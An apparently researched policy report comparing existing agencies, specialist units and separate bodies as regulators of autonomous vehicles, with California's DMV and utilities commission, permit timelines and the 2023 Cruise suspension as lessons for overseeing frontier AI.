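# Existing Agencies or New Specialist Bodies as Overseers of Advanced AI

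## Who can be put in charge, and how to compare them

A legislature that wants public oversight of a new technology has to choose who will read the applications, question the companies and act when something goes wrong. US states have been making this choice since the early 2010s for autonomous vehicles (AVs), which can do all the driving, at least under defined conditions. Governments now face the same choice for frontier AI.

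It is rarely obvious at the time which body should be in charge. When California took up self-driving cars in 2012, the bill as introduced told the Highway Patrol to write the safety rules, according to the legal scholar Smith's *Autonomous Driving Bill Introduced in California (Plus Other State Developments)* (2012). The version that became law that September gave the work to the Department of Motor Vehicles instead, according to *Legal Landscape*, a review of state law for the National Cooperative Highway Research Program. A police force and a licensing department would have approached the job quite differently.

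### Three places to put the job

The cheapest option is a generalist agency, an existing public body whose duties go well beyond the new technology. For example, California's DMV regulates autonomous vehicles, but it also registers cars and tests new drivers.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the firms that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A single model can write software, draft contracts and look for flaws in computer systems, so no government agency is the obvious one to oversee it, as a motor vehicle department is for cars. California still gave part of the work to a generalist agency. A 2025 state law requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with wildfires and earthquakes.

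A specialist unit is an office or committee for one technology inside an existing agency or a governor's office. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, created a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee within his office in 2015. The European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is an example for frontier AI. The powers of these units vary widely. The Washington State Legislature (2018), for instance, wanted a work group on self-driving vehicles only to advise the state's transportation commission.

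A specialist body is a separate organisation, with its own leadership and budget, that oversees one technology. In 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of the most advanced AI models. The nearest example for autonomous vehicles is a 2025 Texas bill that would have created an Autonomous Vehicle Commission but never became law.

### A car that is its own driver

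The AV cases are hard to follow without knowing how the United States divides responsibility for ordinary cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets standards for how manufacturers design and equip vehicles. States license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic law and police the roads, while cities manage things such as kerb space. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. This is preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules. Several states also use it against their cities.

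The arrangement works because a car and its driver are separate, but an AV's steering software is both vehicle equipment, which would normally fall to NHTSA, and the driver, which would normally fall to the state. Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, a report for the District of Columbia's transport department, warn that this overlap can leave gaps in oversight, and there is good evidence of one. In 2019 the California DMV's deputy director, Bernard Soriano, told a meeting of state officials that NHTSA was responsible for motor vehicle safety; the slides appear in the National Governors Association's *How Can States Protect the Public While Promoting Innovation?* (2019). Yet Buckley and colleagues report that NHTSA acknowledged in December 2024 that the data, methods and metrics for comprehensive AV safety standards did not yet exist. It proposed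 a voluntary national programme in the meantime, which stalled when the administration changed.

NHTSA has been active since. It has an Office of Automation Safety, and its *"Driver-Out" Readiness* lists a faster process for exempting unusual vehicles from federal standards, along with revisions to several of the standards. Most of this work removes obstacles to driverless cars. The rules under revision cover equipment such as windscreen wipers and defrosters, which matter much less in a car where nobody needs to see out. None of the work sets a test that the driving software must pass. As late as October 2026, Baker Donelson's *Autonomous Vehicle Statutes and Regulations*, a law firm survey, found that federal statutes and regulations designed specifically for AVs had "yet to materialize."

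States have done most of the regulating of autonomous vehicles (AVs), mainly through permits. A company must hold a permit before it puts its vehicles on public roads, and the permit usually comes with conditions. Many permits cover only an operational design domain (ODD), the places, roads, speeds, hours and weather in which the company designed the AV to drive itself and the state allows it to. For example, a robotaxi might have permission to drive only on one city's streets, below a certain speed and not in heavy fog. Most commercial AVs today drive themselves only within such limits. Outside them, the vehicle has to stop safely or hand over to a human.

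The checks behind a permit matter more than the permit itself. Under self-certification, a company signs a statement that it meets the requirements, and the agency accepts it without an independent test. The US has long regulated cars this way, with manufacturers certifying that they meet federal standards. Under type approval, the usual system in Europe, a government authority approves each model before sale. In its slides at the same 2019 meeting, the US transport department defended self-certification as the better balance of safety and innovation. Texas uses self-certification for AVs, requiring a company that seeks permission to certify, among other things, that its vehicles carry insurance and can obey traffic law.

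### What the motor vehicle administrators recommend

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the officials who administer motor vehicle law in the United States and Canada, gives states the most detailed advice on who should regulate AVs. It is neutral on whether a state should regulate them at all. For states that do, the fourth edition of AAMVA's *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) recommends that each state name a lead agency and that this agency set up a committee. AAMVA lists thirteen kinds of member for the committee, including the governor's office, the police, the insurance regulator, the agency that oversees taxis, and local government. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* had already suggested in 2017 that companies apply to one "designated lead agency" in each state.

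AAMVA does not say which agency should lead, but it asks the motor vehicle department to appoint its own AV lead when another agency has the main job. It adds that this person may eventually need to work on AVs full time. A generalist agency therefore starts small, with an official who works on AVs part time, and the committee supplies the knowledge that official lacks.

The recommended permit process relies heavily on information from the applicant. A company submits a safety plan, a list of its test drivers, proof that it can pay for damage, and a record of the places that have refused it a permit. It also certifies that it has tested the technology under controlled conditions resembling the roads it wants to use, and that its vehicles meet federal standards or have an exemption. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with those standards, which do not cover how well the software drives.

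AAMVA's permit requirement also ends with testing. Vehicles in public service do not need a permit, on the reasoning that companies have by then adequately tested and certified them. This is the weakest step in the guidelines. If NHTSA has no agreed measure of safe automated driving, it is unclear what "adequately" means. California and Texas also both require permission for commercial service, either in addition to permission for testing or in place of it.

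States have more or less followed the advice about a lead agency, though some had chosen one before AAMVA first published guidance in 2018.

| State | Who holds authority over AVs | Kind of office |
|---|---|---|
| California | Department of Motor Vehicles for testing and deployment; Public Utilities Commission for paid passenger rides | Two generalist agencies |
| Texas | Department of Motor Vehicles for authorizations; Department of Public Safety and local police on the road | Generalist agencies |
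| Arizona | Department of Transportation; Department of Public Safety for policing | Generalist agencies, after an early specialist unit |
| Ohio | DriveOhio, an office of the Department of Transportation | Specialist unit |
| Pennsylvania | Department of Transportation, with an advisory committee | Generalist agency with a specialist unit |

### The regulator that no state has built

No state in the table has a specialist body for AVs, and no other US state appears to have created one. The newest schemes also use existing agencies. In July 2026, for example, the District of Columbia's council held a hearing on a bill that would place a commercial AV programme inside the existing transport department.

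Texas came closest to a separate body. In 2025 a state representative, Canales, proposed a commission with eleven voting members in *H.B. No. 3837*. It would have issued permits, made rules for suspending them and held a public hearing after any fatal collision. Operating without a permit would have been a crime. But only the commission's leadership would have been separate, because the bill attached the commission to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, funded it from that department's existing funds and staffed it with that department's employees.

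The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) put the net cost of the proposed Texas body at $327,000 over two years, but noted that nobody could predict the income from permit fees. For the plan that Texas adopted instead, the Board estimated a one-time technology cost of $195,000 at the motor vehicle department. Neither estimate covers a regulator with its own engineers, so neither is good evidence that a new body would be cheap or wasteful.

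The commission bill went to the House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, which seemed unlikely to favor new commissions. It was still pending there on 30 April 2025 and was dead by 2 June, according to BillTrack50's *HB3837* (2025). In the same session another member, Bryant, proposed in *H.B. No. 5426* putting the state's licensing commission in charge of AVs, since its department already licensed ride-hailing companies. The Texas Legislature chose the motor vehicle department, whose board may now make the rules under *S.B. No. 2807*. Cities may not regulate AVs.

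The AV record therefore allows comparisons of generalist agencies with each other and with specialist units, some strong and some purely advisory, but it contains no case of a separate AV regulator. If a motor vehicle department did poorly, that is only weak evidence that a new body would have done better with the same cars, budget and lack of federal standards.

### Expertise, speed and enforcement

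To compare offices as different as a motor vehicle department and the EU's AI Office, it helps to ask the same things of each.

Expertise is the ability to understand the technology well enough to judge it. Staff numbers are the easiest evidence to find, but they are useful only if they count people who work on the technology, not the whole department. Outside reviewers count too. California's DMV drew on PATH, a transport research programme at the University of California, when drafting its AV rules. The best evidence, though the hardest to find, is whether the agency could discover that a company's claim was false. An agency has a way to do this if it can demand raw data or run its own tests, but not if it only files signed statements, however clever its staff are.

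An overseer's speed has two measures, the days from an application or accident to a decision and the months from a law to a working rule. The second took two years in California, where the law passed in September 2012 and the DMV's testing rules, adopted in May 2014, took effect that September. That is a long time for a technology that changes every few months. Quick approvals are little evidence that an agency works well unless it has also shown that it can reject applications quickly, because an agency that checks nothing can approve an application the same day.

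Enforcement covers both the powers an agency holds and the powers it uses, which can be very different. Statutes and rules set out the powers it holds. AAMVA recommends that states be able to suspend, revoke or refuse to renew permits, and to issue fines. This range allows graduated enforcement, in which penalties or restrictions increase in steps, giving the agency options between doing nothing and withdrawing a permit. How an agency uses its powers is harder to interpret. One that has never fined anyone may oversee careful companies, or it may not be looking for violations. The only way to tell is to compare its penalties with the record of accidents and complaints.

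Some agencies will do badly on all of these for reasons that have little to do with their staff. One such reason is a dual mandate, a duty to both promote and regulate an industry. Ducey's 2015 order in Arizona told state agencies to take any steps necessary to "support the testing and operation of self-driving vehicles." An office with such instructions has reason to hire people who are good at attracting companies, to approve quickly and to restrict slowly.

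Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, can have the same result without any such instruction. An agency that depends on companies for its knowledge will tend to see problems as the companies see them. Putting industry people on the board, the usual way to add knowledge, makes this worse. Four of the eleven votes on the proposed Texas commission would have gone to representatives of AV makers and operators, against two for university transport researchers and three for members of the public. New specialist bodies can be captured too, because a body that regulates a single industry has nobody else to listen to and its staff have an obvious next employer. A motor vehicle department with millions of drivers to serve may instead fail by hardly noticing a handful of AV companies.

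Overlapping jurisdiction means that two or more agencies hold legal authority over the same company or activity. Sometimes it helps, because one agency can catch what another missed. But it can also leave one agency with the information and another with the power to act on it. In Texas, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the motor vehicle department can restrict or revoke a company's authorization, while state and local police enforce traffic law. An officer who sees a driverless car run a red light therefore has to rely on the department to withdraw the authorization. AAMVA recommends that states set up a process for reporting traffic violations to the agency that issues the permits. Without one, the department's ability to act on a violation depends on the police deciding on their own to report it.

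## Split authority: California's motor vehicle department and utilities commission

A company that wants to sell driverless rides in California needs permission from two generalist agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the vehicles may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates power and telephone companies, decides whether the company may carry passengers in them and charge fares.

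In 2012 the Legislature passed Senate Bill 1298, which opened public roads to AV testing and told the DMV to adopt the rules it thought necessary for safe operation. The CPUC's authority comes from older law unrelated to automation. That law puts businesses that carry people by motor vehicle for payment under the commission as "charter-party carriers", the category for limousine firms, and robotaxi companies fell into it by default. The commission later wrote rules for them in a case it had opened in 2012 on ridesharing and online transport services. Its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) came out of that case.

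Local bodies regulate taxis in California, while the state regulates charter-party carriers, the category that includes robotaxis. Cities therefore do not regulate robotaxis, even though robotaxis compete with taxis for the same passengers.

### From a test driver to a paid fare

A robotaxi company first needs a statewide DMV permit to test with a driver at the wheel. Under the DMV's 2018 rules, the test driver needs training, three years' driving experience and a record free of drink-driving for ten years. Thirty-six companies held this permit in June 2026, down from a high of 58, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

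The next stage is driverless testing. Since April 2026, a company has had to cover 50,000 miles with a driver before it can get a permit for this stage. The permit confines the vehicles to an approved operational design domain (ODD), which the DMV posts online. The vehicles must have a link to a remote operator, and the police must have a plan for dealing with them. Only six companies have received this permit.

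After another 50,000 miles, this time without a driver, the company can apply to deploy the vehicles, which means putting them into public service. Its application has to name the ODD and include a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. DMV staff check that the application contains all the required information and certifications. The department then issues the permit if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk of a crash or injury. The process combines self-certification with judgement, and the word "unreasonable" gives the department wide discretion. Three companies have received a driverless deployment permit, and one, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, lost it after a crash in 2023.

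At this point the company also needs the commission's approval, though it can apply earlier if it only wants to offer free rides. It applies for a charter-party carrier permit and joins one of four AV programmes. Companies can charge fares only in the two deployment programmes, which the CPUC created in 2020. The other two are pilots, one with a safety driver in the car and one without. Nuro, which fits its driving system to Lucid Gravity cars, is partway through this process. Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service* reports that Nuro holds a DMV permit to test without a driver and a CPUC permit to carry passengers with one, so it cannot yet charge fares.

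To charge for driverless rides, a company must write a passenger safety plan. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a staff ruling on a request from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, lists what the plan must cover. The company must explain how it will protect people riding alone, respond to hostile people inside or outside the car, help passengers find the right vehicle and reach a human during the ride, and handle complaints. To offer shared rides, it must also address harassment between passengers. These measures must work for disabled passengers too.

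The company submits the plan with an advice letter, a type of written request that the commission borrowed from utility regulation. Anyone may protest within 20 days. A company's first request for driverless deployment is a "Tier 3" letter, which goes to the commissioners for a vote. Later changes that materially affect the plan, such as a bigger service area, need only a "Tier 2" letter, which staff can approve if the change is within what the commissioners have already authorized.

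The commission's staff confirm that the company has a DMV permit and insurance, then review its passenger service, but they do not examine how well the car drives. Companies have pointed this out, as Cruise did in its *Reply to Protest and Comments to Application for Driverless Deployment Permit* (2021), which reminded the CPUC that "testing, equipment, and performance standards" belonged to the DMV, along with the operational design domain and what a car does when it leaves that domain. The DMV leaves passenger service mostly to the commission, but its 2018 rules require a way for passengers to talk to the remote operator and bar any company without a deployment permit from charging fares.

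### How long the commission takes

The CPUC publishes the filing date of every advice letter, so its approval times are easy to measure. The day counts below run from filing to the date approval took effect.

| Request | Filed | Approved | Days | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, first | 5 November 2021 | 2 June 2022 | 209 | Commissioners |
| Waymo, first | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 | Commissioners |
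| Cruise, expansion | 16 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 237 | Commissioners |
| Waymo, second | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 | Staff |
| Waymo, third | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 | Staff |
| Waymo, fourth | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 | Staff |

Until 2026, commissioners took seven or eight months to decide, while staff took six to eight weeks. Objectors could still ask the commissioners to review a staff decision. Several did so after the 2024 approval, which the commissioners upheld that June. Waymo could run its expanded service in the meantime because a staff approval stays in force during a review.

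Waymo's fourth request did not follow the pattern. It covered more of Northern and Southern California and a new vehicle, the Ojai, both of which the DMV had approved on 21 November 2025. Waymo did not start selling rides there until August 2026 at the earliest, but the commission was not responsible for the whole delay, and its share can be worked out from the dates in the ruling.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Waiting for |
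|---|---|---|---|
| DMV approval to Waymo's letter | 21 November to 28 January | 68 | Waymo |
| Letter to staff's questions | 28 January to 1 May | 93 | CPUC |
| Questions to Waymo's answers | 1 May to 15 May | 14 | Waymo |
| Answers to approval | 15 May to 14 August | 91 | CPUC |

Waymo took 82 of the 266 days and the commission took 184. In 2024 and 2025, Waymo had filed within eight or nine days of the DMV's approval. This time it may have needed longer because the plan had to cover a new vehicle. Public protest periods took up about a month of the commission's share, with staff cutting the period from 20 days to 10 for the second round.

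The rest of the delay is harder to excuse. Staff had the protests and Waymo's reply to them by 24 February, but waited another 66 days to ask Waymo two questions, about children riding alone and about rider safety during major disruptions. Waymo answered in two weeks. The commission had set 27 June as the limit for its review, and its website describes such a limit as the maximum time allowed. Approval came 48 days after that date, although Waymo's May supplement may have restarted the review period.

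Meanwhile, Waymo's existing service continued under earlier approvals. The CPUC's records show when the DMV approved each area but not when Waymo requested approval, so they are not enough to determine which agency is faster.

### Fourteen years of rules

Writing rules has taken both agencies far longer than applying them. After the 2012 statute, the DMV took two years to bring in rules for testing with a driver and another three and a half for driverless testing and deployment rules, which took effect on 2 April 2018. The rules then stayed much the same for eight years, apart from a 2019 change to allow deliveries.

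The revision alone took 20 months. The DMV published a draft on 30 August 2024, held a workshop that October and opened the formal process on 25 April 2025. It held a hearing in June, changed the text in December and again in February 2026, taking comments each time, and adopted the final version on 28 April 2026. During this process, the Legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777, on how AVs should behave around emergency crews, and the DMV had to incorporate it.

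The CPUC did not allow fares for driverless rides until November 2020, two and a half years after the DMV's driverless rules took effect. In principle, a company could have been allowed to deploy a driverless car during that time but not to charge for rides in it. The delay probably had little effect, since Cruise filed the first request a year after the CPUC was ready to receive one. Cruise got the first driverless deployment permit in June 2022, according to the CPUC.

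The DMV's 2018 rules let a company move from testing with a driver to deployment without completing a set amount of driving. The 2026 rules require a specific amount for each type of vehicle.

| Vehicle | Miles with a test driver | Miles without a driver before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Light-duty, such as a robotaxi | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Heavy-duty, over 10,000 pounds | 500,000 | 500,000 |

Low-speed vehicles, which stay under 25 miles per hour, need only 10,000 miles of testing with a driver. Operators of heavy-duty trucks must drive 100,000 of every 500,000 test miles in California, so they can do most of their testing in other states. The old rules banned driverless heavy-duty trucks.

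A 50,000-mile test proves little about serious crashes. The Assembly's briefing puts the national total since 2021 at two deaths and seven serious-injury crashes. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, which implies at most one such crash for about every seven million miles. A robotaxi system ten times as dangerous would still complete the test without a serious crash more than nine times out of ten. The threshold will catch a company that has barely tested, or whose cars keep having minor collisions. Subtler problems have to be found through the safety case, which according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) must cover hardware, software and operations. Finding them therefore depends heavily on whether DMV staff can spot the weak step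 in an argument that a company's own engineers wrote.

The reporting duties are a clearer improvement. Before 2026, a company that was only testing had to send the DMV crash reports and a yearly count of "disengagements", when the software gave up or the test driver had to take over. Once the company moved on to deployment and its cars began carrying the public, it no longer had to send the DMV either one, though in practice the DMV still received crash data and federal rules required crash reporting.

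Every permit holder must now report crashes to the DMV in the federal format, even if the federal government drops its own requirement. Instead of disengagement reports, companies now report total mileage, system failures and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until a person drives it away or collects it. Each immobilization report states how many minutes it lasted, the speed limit, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks or stalled along with others from the same fleet. Companies that are still testing must also report hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second at more than 5 metres per second squared, for half a second or longer, on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or higher.

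Until then, according to the Assembly's briefing, the DMV knew of immobilizations only from social media and news reports. The department had been responsible for the safe operation of these cars for more than a decade but had not used its legal power to ask for the information.

### Street safety and the limits of a protest

People who objected to robotaxis had been taking their evidence to the CPUC rather than the motor vehicle department. In January 2023 San Francisco's county transport authority asked the CPUC to turn down Waymo's first request. The authority described 911 calls about cars that blocked traffic, mainly on downtown streets and transit routes, for anywhere from a few minutes to hours. The commission still approved the request that August.

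San Francisco challenged the decision. In its filing, the city's transport agency, the SFMTA, complained that the commission had applied the minimum requirements of its 2020 decision without asking whether they were still enough. It argued that by 7 August 2023 the CPUC had evidence that driverless cars had driven over fire hoses, entered emergency scenes or otherwise got in the way of first responders more than 50 times. Yet the commission had not required Waymo to prevent such incidents, or even to count them.

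The commission amended its resolution but kept the approval in force, and the dispute went to court. In 2025, a state appeal court left the approval standing in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission*. The ruling allowed the commission to continue judging requests against its 2020 requirements, which it has done.

San Diego had the same experience in 2026. Its Metropolitan Transit System, which runs buses and trolleys and also regulates taxis, protested against Waymo's fourth request. It feared that stalled robotaxis would block streets and trolley tracks, as had happened in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. It also objected to the effect on taxis and to local governments having no say over where AVs operate. An advisory committee of the agency filed a second protest to defend taxi drivers' jobs. The request also drew 29 letters of support from groups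 including Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the National Federation of the Blind of California and several chambers of commerce.

CPUC staff rejected both protests. The rules allow protests on grounds such as a material error in the company's letter or a conflict with a law or commission order, but a protest may not reopen a policy the commissioners have already settled. Staff wrote that whether an AV can drive safely on public roads is "within the purview of the DMV", and that anyone who wanted to change the policy should take part in the commission's rulemaking.

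This seems a correct reading of the rules, but it was little use to San Diego. The DMV had approved the new area more than two months before Waymo's letter made a protest at the CPUC possible. The commission had closed the record on the first set of issues in its rulemaking on 17 February 2026, the day protests against Waymo's letter were due and six months before staff gave their advice.

One of the two questions that held up Waymo's request in May concerned procedures for "rider safety during operational disruptions", and Waymo answered by describing how it protects riders and the public in major incidents. This is close to what the transit system had raised in February, though the ruling does not credit the protest, so the connection may be a coincidence. Still, the ruling suggests that staff can examine how a fleet-wide breakdown affects passengers in the cars, but not how it affects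 a trolley line where the cars have stopped.

### Whether two agencies leave gaps

San Francisco's case is the best evidence that splitting authority leaves gaps in oversight. According to the SFMTA, the CPUC was not requiring Waymo to report interference with first responders in August 2023. The DMV's rules at the time did not require deployed companies to report immobilizations. The DMV was following the problem on social media, while the people with the evidence had a formal way to submit it to the commission, which regarded street safety as the DMV's job.

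A defender of the split could answer that the agencies check different risks, both of which need checking. A vehicle regulator might never think to ask how a company stops a twelve-year-old from ordering a robotaxi on a parent's account. The CPUC, which has long regulated passenger carriers, did ask. The DMV has continued to monitor road safety since the commission's approval. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from California's freeways over an "imminent hazard to public safety" after Waymo cars had repeatedly entered construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

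This reply is right about passengers, but it gives up the main advantage of overlapping jurisdiction, which is that a second agency can catch the first one's mistakes. Because the CPUC declines to review driving, a robotaxi company in California needs approval from both agencies, but only the DMV checks whether its cars drive safely. The CPUC has no process for noticing if the DMV gets that wrong.

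Merging the agencies might not have closed the reporting gap. The DMV had the authority to close it all along, and eventually did so without any change in who regulates what. A single agency with the same priorities could have been just as slow. But a merger would have sent all the complaints to one agency, which could still have ignored 50 reports about fire trucks but could not have dismissed them as outside its authority.

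The split also leaves it unclear whether a company needs approval from one agency or both to resume carrying passengers after a suspension. If the DMV suspends or revokes a company's permit, the company automatically loses its CPUC authority to carry passengers. The commission's 2018 decision on pilots requires the commission itself to find that it is safe to resume, while its 2020 decision on fares only bars reinstatement until the DMV has acted. The commission was still trying to settle the question in 2026.

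### The commission's unfinished revision

The attempt is part of rulemaking R.25-08-013, which the commission opened on 28 August 2025 to replace the old ridesharing case. The rulemaking also covers driver-assistance systems, partnerships between AV operators and other carriers, and privately owned AVs (CPUC, 2025). Commissioner Matthew Baker's proposed decision on the first issues, *Track 1A Decision* (CPUC, 2026), came out on 4 September 2026, more than six months after the last comments.

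Baker's proposal would let staff reinstate a suspended company once it has its DMV permit back and can show that it has fixed the cause of the suspension. Staff could still refer difficult cases to the commissioners. Waymo wanted staff to have this power. San Francisco's transport agency and its airport wanted to let staff reinstate only pilot programs with a safety driver, and only if the suspension didn't involve safety or misleading anyone. Unions asked for local governments and the public to take part in the decision.

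The proposal also addresses old vehicle rules that do not suit robotaxis. Charter-party carriers have to pass a 19-point inspection, and Amazon's Zoox had to ask for an exemption because its robotaxi, which has no driver, lacks windscreen wipers, rear-view mirrors and a speedometer. Pilot exemptions last at most 12 months and can be renewed once, but the underlying carrier permits last three years, and pilots often run longer than both exemption terms combined. For deployment programmes, the commissioners themselves have to approve each exemption. Nobody had ever contested any of the requests. The proposal would remove the need for an exemption where state and federal law do not require the equipment. It would also let staff grant other routine exemptions, which would last as long as the facts behind them hold.

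Companies in the driverless pilot and in the deployment programme with safety drivers would have to publicly disclose their operating area, hours, weather limits, road types and speeds, as driverless deployment companies already do. Tesla had argued that this information could contain trade secrets. Driverless pilots could also serve airports, with the airport's written consent and a plan for the risks to passengers there.

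The proposal has no legal effect until the commissioners vote for it, which they could have done on 8 October 2026 at the earliest. On 30 October they were still adopting the rules, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. Ride-hail drivers and public employees had rallied outside the commission's meeting the day before, asking for cities to have a say over robotaxis. The commission had declined to give cities a veto in 2020, as Waymo pointed out when San Diego asked for one. Rules on children riding alone, an issue that had helped delay Waymo's request, will have to wait for a later decision.

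### Nevada and Colorado

Nevada also divides the work, but its legislature did so deliberately in a single statute, Assembly Bill 69, passed in 2017. The state's motor vehicle department handles AV testing and the vehicles themselves. The Nevada Transportation Authority, which already licensed limousines and ride-hailing companies, issues permits to companies that carry paying passengers in AVs. California's legislature, by contrast, had to work with a carrier law that predated the technology.

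Colorado's 2017 law requires much less than California's rules. A company whose vehicles can obey every traffic law needs no special AV permit. If they cannot, it needs approval from the State Patrol and the Department of Transportation, which work with companies through a task force. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately regulates carrying passengers for money, as it does for other carriers. Colorado thus has something like the approval that California's utilities commission gives, but most companies need no equivalent of the California motor vehicle department's permit.

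## The Cruise suspension and California's enforcement powers

In the summer of 2023, Cruise and Waymo were carrying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco. Waymo could not charge for those rides, and Cruise could charge only in parts of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let both companies charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour (*CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares*, 2023). By 24 October Cruise had lost its permission to run driverless cars in California.

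### The vote of 10 August 2023

San Francisco had fought the decision for months. All of its supervisors, the city's elected legislators, opposed the expansion. Besides the fire department's complaints, the city's transport agency had logged 600 unexpected stops and other disruptions since June 2022, according to Mission Local (2023).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) responds that both companies could already give free rides across the city at any hour, so the city would have to explain why fares alone would put more cars on the street. This point is fair legally but weak in practice, because a company has much more reason to run a large fleet once it can charge for rides. In July 2023, Cruise's chief executive told investors that San Francisco could handle "several thousand" of its cars, when the company had permission for 303.

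After six and a half hours of public comment, the commissioners voted three to one for each company. Alice Reynolds, Darcie Houck and John Reynolds voted in favor, Genevieve Shiroma voted against, and Karen Douglas was absent. Shiroma wanted to wait until 1 November so that the companies could explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. If her colleagues had agreed, they would have voted a week after the DMV suspended Cruise.

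John Reynolds worked for the CPUC from 2013 to 2019, then as a lawyer at Cruise until 2021, and returned to the CPUC as a commissioner in 2022. He recused himself from AV matters for a year. Bob Stern, who co-wrote California's 1974 ethics law, told Mission Local that the law barred Reynolds from such votes for only that long. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog argued that Reynolds should have stepped aside anyway.

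His vote may have been decisive, because only two of the five commissioners would have supported the resolutions without it. He also criticized opponents for "anecdotal data analysis lacking sufficient rigor." This was harsh on the city, because the companies held most of the data. In the commission's press release, he conceded that the agency did not yet have the data to compare AVs with human drivers.

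Still, this is weak evidence of regulatory capture. Reynolds argued that safety was the DMV's job, and the commission's staff gave San Diego the same answer in 2026. Two commissioners with no reported history at Cruise voted the same way, and Cruise's main competitor got the same permission on the same day. It looks like the commission would have made the same decision with any fifth member. Reynolds's defense of taking part is awkward, though, because he cited his "familiarity with this emerging technology," some of which he had gained at Cruise, one of the two applicants.

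### A request to halve the fleet

Within days, Cruise cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency crews, and on Thursday 17 August one collided with a fire truck. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet while the agency investigated. KQED reported that Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

The DMV said it had "requested" that Cruise halve its driverless fleet, according to a statement quoted in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*, though several accounts call this an order. The department had no power to order a cut. Under its 2018 rules it could suspend a permit, revoke it or do nothing, according to the California State Assembly. So it had to negotiate, and Cruise had good reason to agree because it hoped to expand in San Francisco and needed the DMV's approval. A company with no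 such plans might have refused, leaving the DMV to choose between grounding the whole fleet and backing down.

The commission, by contrast, could modify an authorization as well as suspend or revoke it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so it might have been able to limit Cruise's hours or area by order. But it regarded driving as the DMV's responsibility. On 11 September San Francisco asked the commission to reconsider the August decision, and six weeks later it had not acted on the request, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023).

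### The crash and the missing 20 feet

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market Streets, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

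Nobody seriously disputes that the Nissan driver was at fault for the first impact, but Cruise was responsible for the dragging, which the DMV did not initially know about. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), Cruise met with the department and the Highway Patrol on 3 October and showed them video that ended when the car first stopped, without mentioning any further movement. The department learned of the rest from another government agency, which a DMV spokesperson identified to CalMatters as NHTSA. It received the full video on 13 October.

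Cruise denied this. Its spokesperson, Hannah Lindow, told CalMatters that Cruise staff "showed them the complete video multiple times" at the meeting. The Highway Patrol backed the DMV's account, but Cruise stood by its own.

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Cruise filed the firm's report with the CPUC in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. They found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed any regulator. Cruise planned to play regulators a 45-second video from nine cameras, let "the video speak for itself" and wait for questions.

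At the DMV meeting, an engineer played the video over an unreliable internet connection, which froze or blanked the picture. No one from Cruise told the officials that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise's chief legal officer, who sat in the room with the DMV's director, told the investigators that he left the meeting still unaware of the dragging. All but one of the Cruise participants recalled playing the full video. The other agreed with the DMV's recollection that it was not shown in full. A forensic check of the engineer's computer could not determine which account was correct.

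Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, and that the officials probably could not see the end of it. The evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. The firm still called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

The firm worked for Cruise and interviewed no regulators, so its account of the meeting is one-sided, though it includes evidence that hurt its client. Two senior employees were apparently relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. When the DMV asked on 10 October for footage from all nine cameras, Cruise prepared a longer recording from six, leaving out the low front views that showed the dragging best. DMV officials noticed and demanded the original, which Cruise uploaded the same day.

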